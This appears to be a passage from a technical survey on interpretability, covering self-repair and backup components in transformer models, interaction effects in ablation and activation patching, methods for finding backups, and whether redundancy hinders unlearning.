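In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behavior in a much larger model and named it after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They tested a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". On each prompt, they replaced one whole layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct contribution to the top answer's logit with how far that logit fell after the ablation.

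For most layers, ablation reduced the logit by less than the layer's direct contribution. The expected drop was at least as large as that contribution, because ablating a layer removes it and may also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. In the middle of the network, where this compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

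The size of the compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where the layer's direct contribution explained 92 percent of the variance. Almost all of that compensation came from MLPs erasing less, not from attention layers taking over, so the most predictable self-repair in this experiment mostly didn't come from backup components.

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs when single heads are ablated on ordinary text. They ran several families of models on up to a million tokens from a large text collection, replacing one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text. They defined self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct contribution that is not matched by a fall in the final logit. For example, if a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

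Rushing and Nanda found that many heads in later layers were partly repaired in every model family they tested, but the amount of repair varied widely. The same head could be almost fully repaired on one token and hardly at all on the next. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a useful head improved the prediction. They reject a simple rule such as 70 percent repair for all late heads. The average repair that McGrath and colleagues found for whole layers on factual prompts is therefore not a sound basis for correcting the damage measured when a single head is ablated.

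When repair is incomplete, researchers may still be able to identify important heads. Importance varies so much between components that a head may stay near the top of a ranking even if repair hides much of its effect. But Rushing and Nanda warn that repair can be complete on a narrow set of prompts, and it is nearly complete for the name movers. Both studies also measure only repair of direct contributions to the output, so they give less evidence about heads that act through other heads.

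### Why would a network repair itself?

Self-repair doesn't require dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it can't rely on any one of them. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as the cause, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it. Dropout could still strengthen self-repair in models that use it.

McGrath and colleagues point out that protection against ablation looks like a waste of parameters, since nobody ablates a model in normal use. They conjecture, but did not test, that training occasionally breaks components, which would favor networks that still work when a component fails.

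Rushing and Nanda offer two other explanations. The first is that some self-repair is a side effect of putting the network into states that no input would produce. Normalization is a clear example, because it rescales the vector whether or not this helps. They caution that other apparent repair may have equally uninteresting causes.

The second explanation is the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the vector that many layers receive works as a draft prediction, and those layers tend to reduce its remaining error. For example, several heads can copy a name, and the first to do so also changes the signal that the name still needs to be copied. If an experimenter ablates that head, the signal remains and a later head responds by copying the name.

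Some evidence supports this. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to copy names. On ordinary text, some backups copy names without any ablation, so these heads don't act only as backups. Rushing and Nanda also found that adding some heads' own output to their input makes those heads contribute less, as one would expect if that output signals that the task is already done.

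But the hypothesis does not fit every head. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that heads doing basic jobs, such as looking back at the previous token or detecting repetition, are not repaired. Gong and colleagues' measurements fit that impression, since the circuit could replace much of its last step but not the earlier ones. Ablating the name movers, which perform the last step, did damage of 0.28, compared with 1.31 for ablating the S-inhibition heads together and 1.34 for ablating a group of repetition-detecting heads.

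The explanations are compatible, and different ones probably apply to different mechanisms. The arithmetic of normalization is enough to explain rescaling. Iterative inference is the most plausible explanation for the backup heads.

### The interaction hidden in activation patching

These dependencies also affect activation patching, the most common way to measure a component's importance, which replaces the component's output with its output on another prompt. One version, noising, is ordinary resample ablation: it runs the model on the original prompt, replaces one head's output with its output on a corrupted prompt, and measures the damage. The other, denoising, runs the model on the corrupted prompt, restores one head's output from the original prompt, and measures the gain.

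If a head's contribution did not depend on the rest of the model, restoring it and removing it would have effects of the same size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the two can differ widely in GPT-2 small, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. Restoring name mover 9.9 produces a gain of 2.58, but removing it produces a loss of only 0.29. Restoring S-inhibition head 8.6 produces no gain, because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name for the repetition-detecting heads to detect, but removing it produces a loss of 1.21.

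The difference between the two numbers is the interaction between the head and its bypass, which is everything that reaches later layers without going through that head. The bound given earlier uses the greatest curvature of the downstream computation, but the interaction's exact value depends on the average curvature between the two prompts, in the directions in which the head's output and the bypass change. The interaction is zero if either one doesn't change, or if their effects add everywhere between the two prompts.

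Corrupted prompts that are close to the originals therefore hide interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads by noising and by denoising and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical:

| Task | Corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The two names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
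| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two rows for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small differ only in the corrupted prompts, so a high correlation doesn't show that a circuit has no interactions. Researchers test their methods on small transformers compiled from written programs, because they know exactly how these work. In 99 of 129 such programs, every interaction was essentially zero, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on a trained network.

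This per-head interaction term has the opposite sign convention from I(A,B). If a head needs the rest of the model, noising has a larger effect than denoising and the per-head term is positive, whereas I(A,B) is negative when two components need each other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the per-head convention for a head and its bypass, and the I(A,B) convention for pairs of components. A negative per-head term therefore indicates the opposite of serial dependence.

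In the Greater-Than task, the prompt gives the year an event began and the first two digits of the year it ended, and the model should choose a later year. Earlier researchers described the first few MLP layers as a chain in which most layers rely on earlier ones. A chain should produce negative interactions, and most pairs do. But ablating MLP 1 alone lowers the readout by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 alone lowers it by 0.517, and ablating both lowers it by 1.107. The joint drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops (0.891), giving an interaction of about +0.22. The interaction was still +0.19 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues switched from mean to resample ablation. MLP 2 also has a positive interaction with MLP 3, so it seems to overlap with both of its neighbors.

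### When removing more does less damage

Interactions can make a larger ablation less harmful than a smaller one. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues resampled the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by an average of 4.75. When they resampled all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of 1,000 prompts, so a few unusual cases do not explain the gap between the averages.

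The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it toward the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 in the first case and raises it by 1.08 in the second. The interaction between the two groups is −2.52.

This is another change of sign, so no monotonic rescaling can remove it. It also means that ablating part of a network can do more damage than ablating all of it. If deleting a few heads pushes a score below its level with all heads ablated, the deletion has not necessarily removed more of the capability, because the remaining heads may be actively producing the wrong answer.

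### Do the documented backups really respond?

Gong and colleagues found that ablating the name movers roughly triples the backups' combined direct contribution. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the damage from ablating each of the eight backups before and after resampling the name movers, and found that for some backups it hardly changed. The right-hand column shows the interaction between each backup and the three name movers as a group.

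| Head | Description by Wang and colleagues | Damage, name movers intact | Damage, name movers ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.18 | 0.27 | +0.10 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.13 | +0.02 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.26 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | 0.05 | 0.11 | +0.07 |
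| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" | 0.34 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
| 11.2 | Attends to the first "John" | −0.36 | 0.24 | +0.60 |

When the name movers are removed, three of the four heads that most resemble them barely change. Head 11.2 changes the most, switching from favoring the wrong name to favoring the right one.

The two results conflict less than they first appear to, because a group's total can triple even if several of its members stay the same. The eight interactions add up to about 1.06, of which heads 11.2 and 10.2 supply 0.86. Both studies find that the group as a whole responds and that head 10.6 becomes more important. Gong and colleagues measured a different quantity, a rise of 1.11 in direct contributions, so its similar size may be a coincidence.

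Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and one layer before the third name mover, 10.0. Heads in the same layer all receive the same input, so ablating the name movers cannot change what 9.0 and 9.7 produce, whatever replacement value the experimenter chooses. These two heads therefore cannot be backups that change their output to make up for a loss. Their effect on the answer can change only if later components respond to them differently. Wang and colleagues chose their eight backup heads by their influence after the ablation, not by how much that influence grew, so a head could qualify without having responded to the ablation.

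For the layer 10 heads, the ablation method could matter more. Gong and colleagues set the name movers' outputs to zero, which removes any sign that a head has copied a name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced them with outputs from a prompt with different names, so later heads may still receive the signal that copying has happened. If heads 10.1 and 10.10 depend on that signal rather than on the particular name, they would respond to zero ablation but not to resampling. Zero ablation also causes more rescaling, but the test with fixed divisors suggests this is a minor factor.

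The choice of ablation method is unlikely to explain all of the apparent self-repair. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which preserves the information that a head is copying some name, and still found that the model lost only 5 percent of its logit difference. Gong and colleagues searched for heads whose effect grows, and their search separated the documented backups from other heads about equally well under zero, mean and resample ablation. However, that result describes the backups as a group, not individually. Self-repair in this circuit is well supported, but it is less certain which of the eight heads are correctly labeled as backups. Researchers could find out by applying all three ablation methods to the same prompts and reporting each head separately.

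## How many components interact at once, and how can they be found?

More than two components can back each other up. If three components can each sustain a behavior, ablating any one or two of them leaves the behavior intact, and only ablating all three shows that they matter. A full description of how components interact therefore needs a term for every possible group, and there are far too many groups to test.

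### Interactions of any order

We can always split the damage from ablating a set S into one term for each group of components inside it:

D(S) = the sum of I(T) over every nonempty group T within S.

This is the Möbius decomposition. The term for a single component is the damage from ablating it alone, and the term for two components is the pairwise interaction I(A,B). For three components, it is the part of the joint damage that the single and pairwise terms leave unexplained:

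I(A,B,C) = D(ABC) − D(AB) − D(AC) − D(BC) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

The table shows this calculation for four toy networks with three components each. Each network outputs 1 when intact and 0 when all three components are ablated.

| Behavior | Damage from one | Damage from two | Damage from three | Each pairwise term | Three-way term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
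| Any one suffices | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Any two suffice | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | −2 |
| All three needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

If any one of three components is enough to produce the behavior, every single and pairwise term is zero, so an experimenter who tests all pairs will find no damage. If any two are enough, the three pairwise terms add up to 3, but removing all three components causes a damage of only 1, so the three-way term must be −2.

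The sign of a three-way term is hard to interpret because the term is +1 both when any one component is enough and when all three are needed. The single and pairwise terms distinguish these cases.

Higher-order terms are also harder to measure precisely. A three-way term combines eight readings, including one from the intact network. If the readings have independent errors of the same typical size, the term's error is √8 (about 2.8) times that of a single reading. A ten-way term combines 1,024 readings, so its error is 32 times that of a single reading.

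### How many tests would it take?

A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and about 41 billion groups of four. Even if no components interacted, a test with a 1 percent false-positive rate would flag about 5,000 of the pairs.

Whether testing every combination is practical depends on the model and the type of component. Gong and colleagues took 180 seconds on one GPU to ablate each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B once, using 48 prompts. At that speed, all pairs of heads would take about 26 hours, all triples about a year, and all groups of four about 250 years. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, all triples would take less than three hours. But its 36,864 neurons form 679 million pairs, which would take about five months to test if ablating a neuron takes as long as ablating one of its heads.

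Testing every pair of attention heads is practical, even in fairly large models. Exhaustive testing becomes impractical for triples of heads in those models and for pairs of neurons in almost any model.

### Ten weight rows in a DNA model

Most direct measurements of interactions cover a few components that researchers chose in advance. *Structure is not mechanism* studied rows of the matrix that produces an MLP block's output, where each row writes one number in the residual stream vector. The study looked at rows whose output is unusually large for their layer, because earlier work had found that changing a single weight in such a row can cripple a language model.

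Ablating one of these rows in DNABERT-2 raised the model's loss by 0.0218 and ablating another raised it by 0.0064, but ablating both raised it by 2.0400, about 72 times the sum of the separate increases. The excess over that sum is the +2.01 interaction mentioned earlier, which shrank to +0.05 when the researchers halved the rows' weights instead of setting them to zero.

A pairwise interaction depends on how far each component's output moves. If the downstream curvature were constant, halving both movements would divide the interaction by four. Here it fell by a factor of 38, which suggests that the model still works after moderate changes to these rows but fails abruptly after larger ones. A test at half strength would have greatly understated the effect of removing both rows.

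Both rows are in layer 9, so ablating one cannot change what the other writes. The interaction must come from how later parts of the model respond to the two values. Passive backup would produce this pattern, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes, such as a change in normalization when both large values disappear.

The researchers also tested whether interactions improve predictions for larger sets. They chose ten rows, ablated 118 combinations of them, and compared the summed and fitted additive models with a rescaled sum and a pairwise model. The rescaled sum multiplies the summed prediction by one fitted constant. The pairwise model adds a term for each of the 45 pairs to the fitted additive model.

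They fitted the models on 78 combinations, used 20 to tune them, and predicted the remaining 20. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. At half strength, the fitted additive model scored 0.517 and the pairwise model 0.888. Under full ablation, the scores were 0.581 and 0.790. The researchers then divided the same combinations at random 100 more times, with these median scores:

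| Model | Half strength | Full ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Summed | −0.21 | −0.45 |
| Rescaled sum | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Fitted additive | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pairwise | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The summed model was less accurate than guessing the average. At both strengths, the pairwise model had a smaller average error than the fitted additive model in all 100 divisions. Its largest pairwise term was for the pair described above, although none of the 118 combinations contained only that pair.

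Pairwise terms explain less under full ablation, perhaps because interactions among three or more rows matter more when the damage is severe. The study did not fit three-way terms, so this is a guess. Some of the error must also come from estimating 55 numbers from 78 measurements.

### When a second removal undoes the first

The same study found a stranger pattern in one layer of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model. Ablating row 227 raised the loss by 698.9 percent, ablating row 161 raised it by 287.2 percent, and ablating row 749 raised it by only 2.2 percent. In pairs, the rows had these effects, in percent of the original loss:

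| Rows ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 986.1 | 866.6 | −119.5 |
| 227 and 749 | 701.1 | 772.9 | +71.8 |
| 161 and 749 | 289.4 | 2.1 | −287.3 |

Ablating row 749 almost completely reverses the harm from ablating row 161. Ablating row 749 alone is slightly harmful, but it helps greatly once row 161 has been ablated, so no monotonic rescaling of the loss can remove this interaction. Because a programming error could easily produce such a result, the researchers repeated all six measurements with separate code and got the same values, but they don't offer a mechanism.

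The single and pairwise terms add up to a predicted loss increase of about 653 percent when all three rows are ablated together, which is less than the increase from ablating row 227 alone. The study did not test ablating all three, so the three-way term is unknown.

Both case studies involve rows that researchers picked because they were extreme, and each comes from one model. *Structure is not mechanism* calls them "single-model existence proofs, not population claims." The case studies show that large interactions of either sign can occur, even within one layer, but not how common such interactions are.

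### What subadditivity in Geneformer means

Kendiukhov extended the earlier work on pairs of Geneformer's learned features to triples. Each of the eight triples had one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. In seven of them, all three features related to the same biological process, such as cell division. Kendiukhov ablated every combination of features within each triple in 200 cells and measured the change in features at layer 17. The joint effect averaged 0.74 of the sum of the individual effects for pairs and 0.59 for same-process triples. Only 7 of 5,000 measured effects were superadditive. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens as more features are involved and that the model has no higher-order logic gates among related features.

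The definition of the ratio weakens this conclusion. For three features, it is

ratio = |d(ABC)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|),

where d is the average change in a layer-17 feature divided by how much that feature varies, and the bars mean that the sign is ignored. Suppose ablating A raises a feature by 1 and ablating B lowers it by 0.2. If the effects add exactly, the joint effect is 0.8, but the ratio is 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67. Perfectly additive effects can therefore give a ratio below 1, but never above it, which makes subadditivity look more common than it is.

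Pairwise overlaps alone would produce a larger fall than the one from 0.74 to 0.59, so this fall also isn't evidence of extra redundancy among three features. Suppose each feature has an effect of 1 in the same direction. A pair then has a joint effect of 1.48, so each pairwise term is −0.52. With no three-way term, the joint effect of all three would be 3 − 3 × 0.52 = 1.44, a ratio of 0.48. The measured ratio of 0.59 is higher, which implies a three-way term of about +0.33.

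Genuine subadditivity can have several causes. Two features may carry overlapping information, a feature in layer 5 may depend on one in layer 0, or the readout may saturate after the first ablation.

Saturation could well explain this subadditivity, because the model that identifies Geneformer's features keeps only the 32 strongest at each position and sets the rest to zero. Once a layer-17 feature drops out of the top 32, its measured value is already zero, so further damage to it can't be detected. The one triple that combined two different processes, DNA repair and cell division, had a ratio of 0.56, about the same as the others. This is weak evidence, from a single triple, that the subadditivity has little to do with shared function.

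None of these causes implies backup, which would make the effects superadditive. An experimenter could test for serial dependence by ablating the earlier feature while holding the later one at its normal value, and for saturation by using weaker ablations. The study covered only eight chosen triples in one model, so it provides little evidence about features in general.

### Finding backups by removing the main components first

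Conditional co-ablation, the method Gong and colleagues developed for finding backups, avoids testing every group. It starts with a primary set, components that the researcher already believes perform the behavior. In the indirect object circuit, these are the three name-mover heads. The method then works as follows:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each of the other 141 heads alone and measure how far the logits move.
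3. Ablate the primary set and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each of the other heads in turn and measure how far the logits move from that new starting point.
5. Subtract each head's result in step 2 from its result in step 4, and rank the heads by the difference.

The size of a movement is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its original probability, so the researcher doesn't need to know the right answer to each prompt. A head scores zero if it is equally important in both conditions, and high if it becomes more important after the primary set is removed.

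The comparison captures interactions of every order at once. With three primary heads, a candidate head can take part in three pairwise terms, three three-way terms and one four-way term. The change in the candidate's effect on the logits equals the sum of all seven. The method does not separate the terms, some of which may cancel out, but it needs only 283 ablation runs, compared with 567 for measuring just the pairwise terms.

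Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are impossible to find from measurements of each component in the intact model. In a simplified version of their example, the output is

q + (1 − q) × b,

where q is 1 if the primary component is present and 0 if it is not, and b is 1 if the backup is present and 0 if it is not. A third component, n, does nothing. With the primary component present, the output is 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup has no effect, and neither does changing it slightly. The same is true of n. If the two components are also equally active, any score based on a component's activity, gradient or single-ablation damage must rank them equally. Once the primary component is gone, ablating the backup takes the output from 1 to 0, while ablating n still does nothing.

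The proof covers only measurements of one component at a time. A backup might still be found by comparing components with each other or by studying what they attend to. The proof also assumes that the backup is perfectly dormant, but the backups in GPT-2 small are not.

### How well does the method work?

Gong and colleagues tested whether the ranking puts the eight documented backups above the other heads. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking would score about 0.5.

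| Ranking by | State of the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based importance score | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head | Name movers ablated | 0.758 |
| Growth in the gradient-based score | Both | 0.938 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | Both | 0.941 |
| Effect after, divided by effect before | Both | 0.984 |
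| Similarity of activity to the name movers | Intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | Intact | 0.96 |

The gradient-based version does almost as well, so most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states rather than from how the effect is measured. The last two rows show that the intact model contains useful information in this case, but ranking by attention to the right name requires knowing how the circuit works.

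A score of 0.941 still leaves many errors near the top of the ranking. Only four of the eight documented backups were among the top eight heads, and about six were among the top 20. Some of these errors may come from the list of documented backups, because not all eight heads clearly respond to losing the name movers. To avoid relying on that list, Gong and colleagues built another using only measurements of the intact model. It contained five heads that look like name movers but contribute little. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, while ranking by single ablations scored 0.444.

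The ranking depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage this does. The researchers took 5,000 random sets of three heads and selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and change in the logits. Using these sets as the primary set gave an average score of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

A more practical test compares ablating the name movers and the top eight heads with ablating the name movers and the documented backups. The resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, compared with 1.24 when eight random heads were used instead of the top eight. That improvement is modest given that the intact logit difference is 2.57, so the method is better for narrowing down the candidates than for determining exactly which heads to remove.

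### Results in eight other models

No other model has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues used a different test. They gave eight models random token sequences, each repeated once. As the primary set, they took the four strongest induction heads, which are heads that attend to the token that followed the current token the first time. They then added ten more heads, chosen in various ways, and measured the damage from ablating all 14. The table gives this damage as a multiple of the damage when the ten extra heads were chosen at random.

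| Model | Conditional co-ablation | Single ablation | Gradient-based score | Next ten induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
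| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 | 1.84 |

Conditional co-ablation beat random heads in all eight models, but beat each of the three other methods in only five. This test is also a poor measure of how well a method finds backups, since removing a head that matters in its own right also adds to the damage.

Another experiment isolates compensation better. After ablating a primary set, the researchers froze each remaining head at its normal output, so that it could not respond to the ablation, and measured the extra damage. Across four kinds of primary set in GPT-2 small, this damage had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the conditional score. The evidence outside the indirect object task is therefore encouraging but weak.

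### What if nobody knows the primary set?

The method needs a primary set to start from, and Gong and colleagues leave finding one as a separate problem. The set does not have to be complete, since one name mover was enough for a score of 0.94 in the indirect object task. Including irrelevant heads is more harmful than leaving out relevant ones. Adding one irrelevant head to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

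Two components that fully back each other up are the hardest to find, because neither looks important enough to serve as the primary set. The two rows in DNABERT-2 nearly do this. If a researcher started with one of them, the other would be easy to find, because the damage from ablating it would grow from 0.0064 to about 2.02. But a researcher who didn't know where to start would have to try every component as the primary set, which amounts to testing every pair.

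A researcher can also repeat the search, adding the backups found in each round to the primary set for the next. The number of runs per round is proportional to the number of components, so this needs far fewer runs than testing every group. The search can still fail if an early round adds many irrelevant heads.

### Testing only likely pairs

Geneticists shorten the search by testing genes that probably work together. Lin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025), in *Functional modules predict cancer-relevant genetic interactions in mammalian cells*, estimated from yeast data that testing a well-chosen 1 percent of pairs would find about 10 percent of synthetic lethal ones. For human cells, they grouped genes into modules by whether their loss harms the same cancer cell lines, since such genes tend to share a function. They then tested every pair within each of two modules, one of 199 genes involved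 in growth signals and one of 167 involved in DNA repair. This came to 33,562 of the roughly 200 million pairs in the whole genome.

For comparison, they tested all pairs in a set of 89 genes, 80 of them chosen at random. Interactions were about 5 times as common in the growth module as in this set, and 16 times as common in the repair module. Part of this difference may not come from shared function, because genes that matter more individually tend to have more interactions, and losing a repair gene did much more harm than losing a growth gene. The comparison would be stronger if the random genes had been as important as the genes in the modules.

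Lin and colleagues also improved the estimates of single effects. They fitted each gene's effect to the results of all the pairs containing it, nearly 200 in the growth module, instead of relying on the few constructs that target one gene alone. They then measured interactions against this baseline, which is the same fitted additive model as in the ablation studies.

Reproducibility remains a problem. Another laboratory had tested 3,741 of the same repair pairs, and the two sets of hits overlapped only about 50 percent more than expected by chance. Lin and colleagues also estimate from yeast that searching within modules misses most synthetic lethal pairs.

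A similar search in a neural network could group components whose removal does damage on the same prompts. But removing a component with a full backup does no damage on any prompt, so the search would miss the most important cases. Lin and colleagues partly solved the equivalent problem by adding each gene's close paralogs to its module. Neural networks have no paralogs, but similarity of activity may be a useful substitute, since it scored 0.93 in the indirect object task.

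There is no good reason to expect components in different layers to be independent, so testing only components in the same layer would save time but could miss interactions. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, compares the real effect of ablating components in several layers with the effect if all the others kept their original outputs. The difference equals a sum of within-layer terms plus a cross-layer remainder, and nothing in the proof requires the remainder to be small. In three of five tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Khemais measured a nonzero interaction between components in different layers.

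### Searching for a few large interactions

Another approach assumes that only a few interactions are large, without assuming which ones. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the words or sentences that a language model reads, using the Fourier transform in place of the Möbius decomposition. The Fourier coefficient for a group compares trials in which an even number of its members are missing with trials in which an odd number are missing, averaged over every combination of the other inputs. Random errors tend to cancel in this average but build up in a high-order Möbius term.

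Measuring every coefficient would take far too many trials, so Kang and colleagues choose trials that mix the coefficients into a few hundred sums. If few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient. They then repeat the trials after switching selected inputs between present and missing. This reverses the sign of some coefficients, and the pattern of reversals shows which group of inputs a large coefficient belongs to, much as an error-correcting code recovers a garbled message. With their settings, 1,000 inputs would take about 38,000 trials, compared with 166 million to test every triple.

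In ProxySPEX, Butler and colleagues reduced the number of runs about tenfold. They noticed that when a group has a large coefficient, its smaller subgroups usually do too. In two tasks, more than 80 percent of the subgroups made by dropping one member from an important group were also important. Decision trees find this kind of structure well because they add one input at a time.

How many components interact at once depends partly on the decomposition. Three interchangeable components that serve as backups for each other have a three-way Möbius term and no smaller ones, but they have seven equally large Fourier coefficients: one for each component, one for each pair and one for the triple. The Möbius terms describe what happens as components disappear from an intact network, while the Fourier coefficients describe a network in which each component is missing half the time.

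That difference also limits the method. Each of the seven coefficients is 1/8, but for ten interchangeable components each would be less than 0.001, which is probably too small to detect. A network with half its components missing may also not work at all, even though a text missing half its words may still make some sense. Ablating 15 percent of the filters was enough to greatly reduce the accuracy of the image classifiers discussed earlier.

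Kang and colleagues tested SPEX only on inputs. The ProxySPEX pruning test involved attention heads, but it mainly shows that the method can identify heads the model doesn't need. A direct test would be to run the search on a circuit whose backup heads are already known, without giving it the backups or the name movers, and check whether it finds the backups.

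## Does redundancy make a capability resistant to removal?

Redundancy can defeat a single round of removal, but it is probably not the main reason unlearning fails in current language models. There is better evidence for two other causes: unwanted and wanted skills rely on the same parts of the network, and many methods stop a model from using its knowledge without erasing it.

### Cutting every pathway

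Suppose that any one of k pathways can sustain a capability by itself, so a developer has to cut all of them to remove it. If each cut succeeds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the capability survives with probability 1 − 0.9ᵏ. That is 10 percent for one pathway, 27 percent for three and 41 percent for five. Side effects also accumulate. If each cut lowers the score on a test of wanted skills by one percentage point and these losses are additive, cutting five pathways lowers the score by five points.

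This calculation allows only one attempt per pathway. A developer who can detect the surviving pathways can try again, with these chances that the capability survives:

| Pathways | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 0.5% |

The extra rounds add few cuts because only a tenth of the pathways need a second one. Five pathways take about 5.6 cuts on average over three rounds.

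The cuts may not be independent. Suppose each cut fails 10 percent of the time. If a single flaw, such as training text that omits an important topic, causes every failure, the cuts all succeed or fail together, and the capability survives 10 percent of the time regardless of the number of pathways. If no two cuts fail together, a capability with five pathways survives 50 percent of the time. In either case, redundancy is a serious obstacle only if the developer can't find the pathways that remain.

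### Reaching a dormant backup

Ranking components by single ablations will miss a dormant backup, but ranking them again after the first removal may reveal it. Wang and colleagues identified the backup name movers in GPT-2 small this way, and Gong and colleagues found that ablating both the name movers and their backups did far more damage than ablating the name movers alone.

Training with gradients repeats the search automatically. A gradient measures how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly, and training recomputes it at every step. Suppose two pathways have strengths a and b between 0 and 1, and the output is

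1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

A small reduction in b lowers the output by (1 − a) times that reduction. If a is 0.99, changing b has almost no effect on the output, so training barely changes it. Once a has fallen to 0.5, the effect of changing b is 50 times as large. If both strengths are exactly 1, both gradients are zero and training changes neither, but few real pathways are likely to have a strength of exactly 1.

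Some experiments suggest that training can change components that a one-time ranking misses. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) reports that using gradients to choose where to intervene worked better than ablating the neurons or weights most active on the unwanted task. Ablating individual weights worked much better than ablating whole neurons, so part of the problem was that neurons were too coarse a unit, which is unrelated to backup components.

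*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports that setting four learned features to zero while the model ran left an unwanted behavior at 88 percent, but fine-tuning the model with the same features held at zero reduced it to 0 percent. The paper concludes that redundant circuits had compensated for the missing features. But the four features may not have mattered much, and the fine-tuning may have removed the behavior by itself. Fine-tuning with four unrelated features held at zero would help separate these explanations.

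### How many pathways are there?

Several language models contain pairs of neurons that appear to back each other up. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for such pairs in two multilingual models and in the English models BERT and GPT-2. They used gradients to find neurons that matter for a fact, such as the capital of Tanzania. They kept the neurons that barely lowered the probability of the right answer when suppressed alone, then suppressed these in pairs and recorded the pairs whose suppression lowered it substantially.

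This procedure selects superadditive pairs, so finding some of them is weak evidence of how common they are. In addition, the readout was a probability, which can make additive effects look superadditive. The search also began with neurons that already had a measurable influence, so it would miss a fully dormant backup.

Chen, Cao and colleagues call these neurons "degenerate" rather than redundant because each may also help store other facts. Deleting one may leave the target fact intact and damage a different one. In that case, redundancy increases side effects because a developer has to delete more neurons that also help store other facts.

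Several subnetworks can each be sufficient for a task without being backups for one another. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for sets of connections between components that can do the indirect object task when every other connection is set to zero. They found two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that share only 96. Each set alone produced the right name on every prompt, but removing either one from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46 percent, roughly chance.

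The two sets did not act as backups, because removing one did not leave the other working. The 96 shared connections may be essential, or the rest of the network may interfere once one set is gone. The search also rewarded sets whose removal breaks the task, so it would tend to miss true backups. Whatever the reason, a developer would have needed to cut only one set to break the task.

Chen, Jin and colleagues also removed connections from a single path, the one from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output. Removing any one of its three connections left accuracy at 99.8 percent or more, removing any two lowered it to about 31 percent, and removing all three lowered it no further. The toy network in which any two of three components suffice behaves the same way. But cutting one connection already breaks this path, so it's hard to see how the three could back each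 other up. The first cut may also have reduced the logit difference without much effect on accuracy.

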